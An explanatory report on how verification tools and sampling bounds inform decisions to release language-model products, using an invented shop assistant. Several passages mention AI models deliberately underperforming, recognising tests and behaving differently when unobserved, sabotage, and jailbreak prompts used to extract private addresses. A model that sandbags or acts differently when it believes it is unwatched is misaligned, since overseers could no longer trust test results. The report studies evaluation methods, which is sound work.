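# Verification tools for language models and the decision to release

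## What verification tools do and what a release decision needs

A verification tool is software or a procedure that checks a claim about a language model, or a product that contains one, and returns evidence for or against that claim. Companies run these tools before a release decision, which is the choice to deploy a system, deploy it with limits, or hold it back. Test results inform that choice but don't determine it.

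An online shop for household goods wants a support assistant to handle 2 million conversations a month. (The shop and its figures are invented.) The shop rents a model from a developer and adds written instructions, a search over its help pages, a tool that looks up orders, and a tool that pays refunds of up to $100. Human agents handle anything larger. The team worries most that the assistant will promise refunds that the shop's policy excludes. So the team picks 1,000 customer requests at random from last year's support chats, runs the assistant on them, and has a second model grade the replies. The grader flags no forbidden promises. The assistant has passed the test, and a manager must decide whether to release it.

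### Verification, evaluation, audit, certification

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a usable set of definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is wider, and covers any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Certification ends in a formal declaration, by a body with the standing to make one, that a product or a firm meets a standard. (Researchers also speak of a "certificate" in a mathematical sense: a bound or proof about behaviour, together with the assumptions under which it holds. That is a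 different thing from a seal of approval.)

By these definitions, the shop has done an evaluation, but no one has done an audit. If the shop had a specific claim in mind, it has also done a verification.

Actual usage is much looser. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that deal with audits of AI systems beyond the model alone. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", mostly without indicating the auditor's position or qualifications, and only 3.4% include a standard or certification among their outputs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes independence in its definition of "audit", whereas some of the protocols that Davis and colleagues reviewed allow an auditor from inside the firm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for the examination of the technology and uses "assurance"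 when the examination also covers the company's processes. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) combines three of the terms by defining audit as a "verification layer" that validates claims. Even "evaluation" has no settled meaning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses it for a set of tasks, but notes that other people call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

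The exact wording matters because people rely on it. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the public's resulting belief that an audit guarantees more than the auditor had a mandate to check. If the developer advertises an audited model, the shop's manager still has to find out which claim the auditor checked, and on what.

### Model, system and deployment

The "on what" can be the model, the system or the deployment. The model is the trained network, a large file of numbers (the weights) that turns text into more text. The system is the model plus everything else that determines how the product behaves: the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), the tools, the sampling settings that control how the model picks its words, and the safeguards. Together with the model version, these make up the configuration. The deployment is the system in use among the shop's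 customers, staff and suppliers.

Each level can fail in ways that tests of the level below would not catch. A sound model may be connected to a refund tool that pays the wrong order, and a sound system may pass difficult cases to human agents who have stopped reading the handover notes. Even a perfect benchmark score does not protect a company from losing access to its model. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, an Argentine financial-technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.

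Most measurement is done at the level of the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% the full system. They also describe an audit of melanoma-classification "systems" that measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. Testing the full system is more relevant but also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each widening of scope, from model to system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance.

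A frontier laboratory therefore has to test what anyone could do with its model, while the shop has to test how one configuration will behave with its own customers. The laboratory's results cover only a little of what the shop needs to know.

### Forms of release and what a company can take back

Release comes in degrees. A developer can keep a model for internal use, though Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a model that never reaches an outside product. It can give limited access to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model able to find severe software vulnerabilities. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how Anthropic opened Mythos to several organisations so that they could secure their own systems. A developer can also offer general access through an app or a programming interface,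 or publish the weights, which lets anyone copy, run and alter the model.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can narrow access, patch the system or switch it off. These steps can stop further failures but can't undo past ones, where the customer has already read the promise or the stranger already has the address. A developer that releases the weights can't switch off the copies people have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that monitoring weakens as versions spread, because nobody can trace them all, and it warns developers against adopting tests designed for closed models. It asks them to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in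 dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and cites evidence that this gap widens as models grow. A test of an open-weight model with its refusals in place measures a configuration that anyone who downloads the model can change.

How much evidence a release needs depends in part on how easily it can be limited and reversed. The shop can reasonably start with less evidence than a laboratory about to publish weights, because it can send 1% of its conversations to the assistant and turn it off the same afternoon.

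### From the score to the choice

Between the test and the decision lies a chain of inference with five steps. For the support assistant they are:

1. The score: in 1,000 test conversations, the grader flagged no forbidden promise.
2. The behaviour on the test distribution: how often the assistant would make such a promise across all the requests from which the team drew its 1,000.
3. The behaviour in use: how often it will do so with the customers who actually turn up.
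4. The expected harm and benefit of running it.
5. The choice to release it, release it with limits, or hold it back.

Only the score comes out of the test. Everything after it needs something from elsewhere.

To estimate the failure rate across the test distribution from the score, the team needs a fair sample, a reliable grader and some allowance for chance. The shop drew its requests at random, which many testers do not. But its grader is a language model, and the shop has not checked it against human judgements on a representative sample, as the International Network advises. The score also depends on chance, both because the cases are a random draw and because the model's outputs can vary between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Statistical methods can estimate the resulting uncertainty. The US standards institute NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of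 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For the shop, the natural choice is an upper confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate with a stated risk of error.

To draw conclusions from this about behaviour in use, the team has to assume that next month's conversations will resemble last year's. They may not, because last year's customers were writing to human agents, and people may well push a machine harder or try to trick it. The team also has to assume that the configuration will not change, and that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still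 gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study covers medical use rather than refunds, but the mechanism (real users ask things that the test writers did not) is hardly specific to medicine.

The expected harm depends on the number of conversations and the harm each failure does, and the test measures neither. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At 2 million conversations a month, the assistant would make 200 forbidden promises, and if the shop honours each one at an average of $60, it loses $12,000 a month. A manager might accept that loss. The same number of failures would be much more serious if the assistant were telling customers that a recalled heater was safe to leave on overnight. The decision also depends on how the assistant compares with whatever it replaces, including human agents, who also promise refunds they shouldn't,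 at a rate the shop may never have measured.

Laboratories face the same difficulty with less information to guide them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that among the hardest parts of some assessments is deciding what level of performance would really lower the barriers to severe harm. One common approach is to compare performance with that of human experts, and to conclude that the barrier remains if a novice using the model still performs well below an expert on key tasks. As the Forum notes, this assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as capabilities approach expert level. No test of the model can check that assumption, because it comes from a view of how weapons programmes fail.

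A release decision also needs a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and on whose behalf. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* separates verification, which checks results against policy and thresholds, from validation, which settles whether the claim is acceptable given the organisation's appetite for risk and external criteria. The International Network's guide does not cover the interpretation of results. Two competent managers could agree on every figure about the assistant and still decide differently, because one has a cheap fallback and the other has angry customers waiting. Some laboratories try to bind themselves in advance through safety policies that name the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Besides releasing or withholding the assistant, the manager could release it without the refund tool, though strictly speaking the score applies only to the old configuration.

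Testing is still necessary. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but he ranks their results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

### Four kinds of claim

The claims that verification tools address fall into four kinds, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

A verification tool can put a bound on a failure rate, for example that the assistant makes a forbidden promise in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The bound applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so it means little until someone specifies that distribution.

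A tool can check whether an assistant behaves consistently, for example whether it gives two customers the same answer when they ask about the same broken kettle in different words. This is useful to know, but an assistant that misreads the warranty terms the same way every time is also consistent.

Other tools test whether a system has a capability. The shop wants to know whether a determined user can get another customer's address out of the assistant. A laboratory wants to know whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Both questions concern what the system can do when someone tries hard, so how often it happens in ordinary use hardly matters.

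Finally, a tool can check identity, meaning that the system in use is the one that was tested. If it isn't, results of the other three kinds don't describe the system people are using. Firms are most likely to take this claim for granted. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights to save money or reduced how much text the model can take in. Laboratories face a similar problem during training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring whether they can test a snapshot (a saved copy from partway through training) and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. The Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

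### Why finding something is stronger evidence than finding nothing

A test can show that the assistant can leak addresses by finding a single leak, but even a thousand conversations without one can't rule out leaks, because someone may later try a prompt, a combination of tools or a trick that the tests didn't include.

A leak in a test is much stronger evidence than a clean result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that a determined user could extract an address. If the weakness exists, the team's test has a 50% chance of exposing it; if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a leak multiplies the odds of a real weakness by 0.50/0.01, or 50, which raises its probability from 50% to 98%. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.99, or roughly one half, which lowers the probability from 50% to 34%. For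 a clean result to lower the odds by a factor of 50, the test would need to expose an existing weakness about 98% of the time.

Testers rarely know that detection rate, and they have good reason to fear it is low. A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. Safety training can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions with reduced restrictions for testing only. A model may also deliberately underperform. Months after launch, better prompts or tools may draw out a capability that nobody could draw out before. The Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for improvement, or treating a result as valid for a limited time.

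Positive findings can be wrong too. The International Network lists ways in which models score highly without solving the task, such as searching for the answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. But a person can usually settle the matter by reading the transcript and running the case again. An attack that nobody thought of leaves no transcript. (A single finding also has a limit of its own, since one leak is no guide to how often leaks occur.)

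A negative result is stronger evidence when people have looked harder for the problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked for such goals. In the shop's test, nobody tried to make the assistant misbehave. The 1,000 requests came from ordinary customers with ordinary complaints, so the clean score is almost no evidence of what a determined user could get out of the assistant.

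## Stating a claim that a test can settle

Suppose the team tells the shop's manager that the assistant "is safe on refunds". No test result could prove the team wrong. If the assistant promises a forbidden refund the next day, the team can answer that this was one promise in thousands, or that the customer set out to trick it, or that a colleague had edited the system prompt since the test. To close off these answers, the team has to fix five things before it tests anything: the behaviour that counts as a failure, the distribution of inputs, the configuration, the failure rate it will tolerate, and the confidence it requires. A finished claim could read:

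> In fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the assistant promises a refund that the shop's written returns policy excludes. Each conversation opens with a request drawn at random from last year's support chats. The claim covers the September model version with system prompt 14, help-page search, order lookup, a refund tool capped at $100, default sampling settings and no output filter. The team accepts the claim only if its method would wrongly clear a worse assistant at most 5% of the time.

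The behaviour is harder to define than it looks. "I'm sure we can get that money back to you" may be a promise or just politeness, so the team needs a written rule with borderline examples, and a grader that follows it. The choice of grader can change the finding. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a language model to judge replies, then checked how the results would have differed with a simple keyword-based refusal classifier. The classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

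The claim covers last year's chats, rather than "our customers", because the team can only sample conversations that already exist. The unit also matters, since a conversation with ten replies gives the assistant ten chances to fail. The failure rate per reply can therefore be a tenth of the rate per conversation.

The tolerated rate depends on the shop's costs. That rate and the required confidence determine how many conversations the team must run. For a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 conversations are far too few.

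For the worry about leaked addresses, the team's claim would have to describe an attacker, because a random draw of ordinary requests is the wrong distribution. The team could claim, for example, that a skilled tester with a normal customer account and 40 hours can't extract another customer's address. That claim wouldn't cover an attacker who works for longer.

It's better to define the claim before choosing a benchmark than to pick a familiar benchmark and then decide what its score means. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide, puts defining objectives and choosing a benchmark together at the start, and states that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

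### Whether a test measures what its name says

A precise claim doesn't help if the test measures something else. Suppose the shop scores "refund handling" as the share of conversations without a forbidden promise. An assistant that passes every customer to a human agent gets a perfect score. The score lacks construct validity, which a test has when it measures what it is meant to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found patterns in what the benchmarks measure, the tasks they use and how they score them that undermine the resulting claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites the review's findings that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27% relied at least partly on convenience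 sampling, which means using whatever cases are easy to get.

One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should match closely (convergent validity), and more closely than either matches the ranking from a benchmark of something else, such as reasoning (discriminant validity). Among safety benchmarks with the same label, the rankings often matched weakly or not at all.

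The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

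Good safety tests can still agree only weakly, since "safety" may cover several largely unrelated properties. Models that score better on refusing harmful requests tend to score worse on tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), as those tests' designers expected. But a manager who sees only a combined safety score can't tell whether a rise means fewer bad promises or more customers turned away needlessly.

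### What eleven alignment benchmarks score

Even a valid test may cover only part of what users need. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven benchmarks of alignment, meaning roughly whether a system does what people intend. Ten are influential, and the other, JudgeBench, is a control that tests models used as graders. Two trained coders from outside the author team read the papers and documentation and scored each benchmark on eight dimensions of interaction, such as asking for clarification, keeping track of earlier turns, and working within a realistic workflow. A benchmark scored 0 if it ignored the dimension, 1 if it touched on it, and 2 if it explicitly measured it. Any score above 0 needed a supporting quotation. The coders agreed on 81 of the 88 scores.

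All eleven benchmarks scored 0 on verification support. None of them tests whether an answer helps the user to check it, for instance by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Answers that do this would be useful to the shop, because a customer who gets a link to the relevant clause of the returns policy can catch the assistant's mistake. Only τ-bench scored as high as 1 for letting users steer how the model works.

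The coders then added five more benchmarks and again recorded only zeros for verification support, partly because the coding was strict. One coder gave HELM, a large benchmark suite, a 1 for its explanation metrics, but the score became 0 because those metrics serve researchers rather than users. HELM was the only disputed case among the sixteen benchmarks, so a softer rule would have changed the results little.

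### Does a model's score carry over to the product?

Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that scores for a model can't support claims about its deployment. They write behaviour in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, search, tools and interface) and C is the context (the users, the task and the oversight). Imagine two clinics with the same model. One passes questions straight through, while the other makes the model ask about current medication and allergies first. Asked about a drug interaction, the two systems behave differently although M is identical, so no measurement of M alone can tell them apart.

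That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's title. Even if M doesn't determine B, it can still predict B very well if S and C usually make little difference. How much difference they make is an empirical question.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four system prompts, and coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had been used. A prompt that asked for verification support raised Claude Opus 4.7's mean score on that dimension from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four prompts, and Llama-4-Scout did best with no special prompt. Each of these means is based on 12 transcripts. The prompt that raised Claude's score asked for the behavior the coders were scoring, so the improvement largely shows that Claude follows instructions. GPT-4o's constant score counts against the thesis, since its mean under any one prompt would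 have predicted its mean under the other three.

Gringras ran a much larger test, with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. The models were tested both without a scaffold and inside three different ones. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the scaffold only 0.5%. With two of the scaffolds, scores stayed within 2 percentage points of the bare model's on average. In one of these the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other uses several agents. The third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate workers, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options in the process, and changing from multiple-choice to open questions by itself moves scores by about 5 to 20 points.

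Some models' scores moved far in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. One caveat is that Opus was also the main model Gringras used to build the test pipeline, though the overall drop remained when Opus was excluded.

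The thesis therefore holds in a weaker form. A bare-model score is often a decent guide to the product, but the score alone can't show whether a particular combination of model and scaffold is an exception. The shop can reasonably use published scores to shortlist models, and should then test the assistant it means to release. It also shouldn't assume that a scaffold can only make things worse. Claude's verification support rose nearly fivefold in the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, even though they treat lower-level evidence as an upper bound on what the deployed system will do.

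Their practical proposal is better than that rule. They want papers to replace "model M is aligned" with a statement that names the model, scaffold, context and dimension measured. This is close to the five-part claim, but it lacks a tolerated rate and a required confidence, so an author could name all four without specifying what result would count as failure.

### Testing what users get

Sometimes the published results describe a configuration that outsiders can't use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. Apple's technical report gives results for the model with private, task-specific additions, such as those for summaries, but developers get the general base model.

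The auditors used an ordinary laptop to send fixed sets of questions through the public interface, and gave the same questions to three open models of similar size. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, Apple's model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time (95% interval 60% to 77%). The worst of the other three did so 26% of the time. Apple's model also refused 57 of 310 harmless requests for summaries, while the others refused none, and its more permissive setting made no real difference. Making a single threshold stricter or looser wouldn't fix both faults.

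Users get little warning of the errors. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 out of 100 and didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features of the output, such as length and hedging, and it barely beat guessing.

They then kept the same weights but added a wrapper that asks the model each question five times and withholds the answer if the samples disagree. On 76 of the false-premise questions, this cut confident invention from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the answers given from 43% to 83%, but the system answered only 28% of the questions. A failure rate quoted for "the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says whether the wrapper was used.

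Pandey and colleagues argue that audits should target the configuration developers can ship, because claims about the private version don't transfer to the one developers can ship and outsiders can't check them. Their argument is good, but the audit can't show how much the two versions differ, since the auditors had no access to the private one. The 69% figure also applies to their own trick questions, which real users may rarely ask. The comparison with the other models is even looser, because those ran on a hosted service rather than on a device. The auditors also didn't record the build or the operating-system version, so their own claim doesn't specify a complete configuration, and an update may since have changed the rates.

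### Evidence from inside the model

The methods discussed so far measure only a model's outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside the network. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that this evidence is relevant to deployment, but consider it a fallacy to make it the decisive condition.

They argue that a deployer doesn't need to understand a model's internals if someone can check its outputs independently, and that understanding isn't enough if nobody monitors the system or answers for it. They point out that societies license surgeons based on exams, supervised practice and outcomes, without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision. They also cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between the detection of hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's actual output. Finally, they argue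 that permission should attach to a particular use rather than to a model in general, because capability is uneven. In a field experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial task correctly.

They propose a reporting standard with six components, Verification Coverage, in place of an internal explanation. The last column shows what the shop might offer.

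| Component | Question | Possible evidence from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls inside the authorised purpose? | The share of chats about orders and returns |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A comparison of each refund promise with the policy |
| Monitoring maturity | Would the deployer notice failures and drift? | A plan for staff to grade a random sample every week |
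| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | The name of the manager |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A route to a human agent, with response times on record |
| Revocation readiness | What triggers a restriction or withdrawal? | A written failure rate at which the manager turns off the refund tool |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest component score, so a single 0 is enough to withhold authorisation. This rule is demanding. In a review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

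But the standard mostly records whether arrangements exist. An assistant that promised a forbidden refund in one chat out of ten could still score 1 on all six components, so the shop would also need the five-part claim. Konrad and colleagues say that passing only means a deployment can be considered.

The best reason to look inside a model is that it may recognise a behavioural test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently in use. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans and 0.5 for guessing. If a model misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, another 10,000 test conversations will tighten the bound on the failure rate without solving this problem. Internal evidence might reveal what triggers the misbehaviour, and Konrad and colleagues grant that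 such evidence is plausibly the most direct signal of a deceptive objective.

Two of their arguments are also weaker than they look. The clinical gap is a problem for predicting or repairing outputs from the internals, but an auditor can still learn from the internals about a hazard that the output omits. And the comparison with surgeons relies on long experience of how people behave when nobody is watching, and we have no such experience with a newly trained model.

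The value of internal evidence therefore depends on the claim. Anyone can check the shop assistant's promises against the returns policy, and studying the bare weights wouldn't settle how the assistant behaves with system prompt 14 and a refund tool. A laboratory's claim that its model won't sabotage work when it believes it is unobserved is harder to test, because testers can't be sure they have ever created that condition. For that claim, evidence from inside the model may be the best available on whether the test results would hold in that condition.

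## Bounding a failure rate by sampling

To test the claim that its assistant makes a forbidden promise in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the shop takes a random sample of requests, grades the resulting conversations and counts the failures. It then uses a short formula to calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate from that count.

### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of conversations. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The team looks for the rate u at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

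(1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/n.

After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 0.1%. In 2 million conversations a month, that still allows about 2,000 forbidden promises, which would cost the shop $120,000 at an average of $60 each. The shop has only 1,000 clean conversations, which give a bound of 0.3%, or about 6,000 promises. The team needs about 30,000 clean conversations to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. A claim of 1 in a million would take 3 million, more than the assistant will handle in a month, so testers need other methods for failures that rare.

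The 95% describes the method. If the assistant's true failure rate were above 0.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in a test of 3,000 conversations. The chance that this particular assistant's rate is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

The true rate may also be far below the bound. In one example in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), none of the sampled outputs was harmful, and the method returned a lower limit of zero. A sample with no failures could come from an assistant that never fails or from one that fails once in 5,000 conversations.

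### When the test finds failures

The general formula is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the team finds k failures in n conversations, the bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. With k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − u)^n, which is the formula for a clean run. For 3,000 conversations it gives:

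| Failures found | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | Failures a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 3,200 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 4,200 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 7,000 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half, which may tempt the team to fix the system prompt and rerun the test until it gets a clean run. Each rerun gives an unacceptable assistant another chance of up to 5% to pass. If the team tests ten unacceptable versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

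The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, and 3,000 conversations without a failure give a bound of 0.18% instead of 0.10%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to choosing a prompt for a guardrail, a model that blocks malicious inputs. It counts the attacks that each candidate prompt misses on the same set of examples. The shop could also choose one version first and test only that one on fresh conversations, which would let it use the full 5%.

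### Independence and a fixed configuration

The bound holds if the conversations are independent, the configuration stays fixed, the test distribution matches the deployment distribution, and the grades are correct. The formula gives a bound of 0.1% for 3,000 clean conversations even if some of these assumptions are false.

Suppose the team gets its 3,000 conversations by taking 300 real requests and rewording each one ten times. If the assistant mishandles a request either in every wording or in none, the team has learned about only 300 requests, and the bound should be 1%. Replies within a conversation also depend on each other, but this doesn't affect the bound if the team counts conversations instead of replies. Dependence becomes a problem when it extends across conversations, as it does if the assistant remembers earlier customers or if all the test runs change the same order database.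 *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from such dependent records among the open problems for agents built on language models.

Changing the configuration makes some or all of the evidence irrelevant. If the provider replaces the model halfway through the test, only the last 1,500 conversations come from the assistant that customers will use, and the bound is 0.2%. If the provider replaces it the day after the test, the shop has no bound for the new assistant, though it may have good reason to expect similar behaviour.

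The hardest condition to meet is that the test conversations match those in deployment. If 5% of real customers press the assistant in ways that nobody tried on last year's human agents, and it gives in to 10% of them, the failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, or 10,000 forbidden promises a month. Testing more conversations from the archive wouldn't reveal these failures, because the archive contains no such customers.

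### Writing the distribution down

If no archive exists, or if it lacks the cases that matter, testers can construct a distribution themselves. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The programmer stores the parts of possible prompts in a graph. Its nodes might be questions, diseases or objects on a road, and its edges connect related items. For each test, the program picks nodes at random, with probabilities the programmer sets, and puts them into a template to form a prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model, passes the answer to an external grader, and records a success or a failure. After a set number of runs, it computes a Clopper-Pearson interval or another bound.

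One program tests whether a model stays safe throughout a conversation. It uses a graph in which the nodes are questions that ask for harmful help and the edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question, then one of its neighbours, then a neighbour of that one, and asks the model all three in turn. The conversation counts as a success only if all three answers are safe.

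Lumos starts every run from the same state with fresh randomness to keep the runs independent. It also requires that the grader and other tools carry nothing over between runs and don't change during the test. A language model used as the grader therefore needs a new session for each run, with no stored answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that read images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. Each program picked the scene's contents, had a simulator render an image from the vehicle's viewpoint, and asked the model a yes-or-no question. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, each based on 200 scenes:

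| Question | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues cite the 3–10% result in their abstract as evidence that Qwen2-VL gives "incorrect and unsafe responses" at least 90% of the time when asked about right turns in the rain. The figure is sound, but "unsafe" overstates the problem. The road was clear in every one of these scenes, so the right answer was always yes, and the model's error was to advise against turning. Llava made a worse error in the stopping test, when it answered that the road was clear despite a barrier directly ahead. But the score for that test combines missed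 barriers with needless stops, so a manager can't use it to work out how often the dangerous error happens.

The intervals also apply only to the simulator's images, in the proportions the programmer chose. Lumos makes those choices explicit, so a critic can at least read and dispute them.

In a second application, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether models leak private data. They took ten prompts from a collection of Enron emails that invite a model to complete someone's address, and put random mixtures of jailbreak instructions (text meant to break a model's safety training) in front of them. For each resulting prompt, they used a verifier from *BEAVER* (2025) to calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of a leak across all the answers the model could generate, whereas testers usually sample one answer. Only the prompts were sampled, 50 for each of the ten tests.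 The average lower and upper bounds were 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 (4B), and 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2 (3B).

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval for both models was only 1% to 6%. They attribute the gap to the default settings, which don't cover everything the models could generate. For a product that keeps those settings, the lower figure is the relevant one. If someone else can change the settings, as anyone can with downloaded weights, the lower figure is falsely reassuring.

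### Certifying when a model may answer alone

A company may also want to know which questions a model can answer without a human. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) studied a simple rule for this. The model answers and states its confidence as a number. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the answer goes out; otherwise the question goes to a person. For each candidate threshold, Shen counted the answers that would go out and the errors among them, and computed the Clopper-Pearson bound. Because the procedure picks a threshold after seeing the errors, Shen divided the 5% by the number of candidates.

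Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). That makes 22 pairs of model and benchmark, each with 200 questions for setting the threshold. With a permitted error rate of 20%, only three pairs received a certificate:

| Model and benchmark | Share of test questions the model answers | Errors among those answers |
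|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a permitted error rate of 10%, no pair earned a certificate. Qwen2.5-14B missed out on ARC, even though it made errors in only 8.1% of its answers, because the sample was too small. For 200 answers and a single threshold, the formula gives a bound below 10% only if the model makes at most 12 errors. The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average, and with 20 candidate thresholds the limit falls to 8 errors, or 4%. A model with a true error rate of 8% would make about 16 errors in 200 answers, and it would need roughly 2,000 questions to have a fair chance of a certificate. The missing certificate therefore shows a lack of evidence, and a manager shouldn't read it as proof that the model's error rate exceeds 10%.

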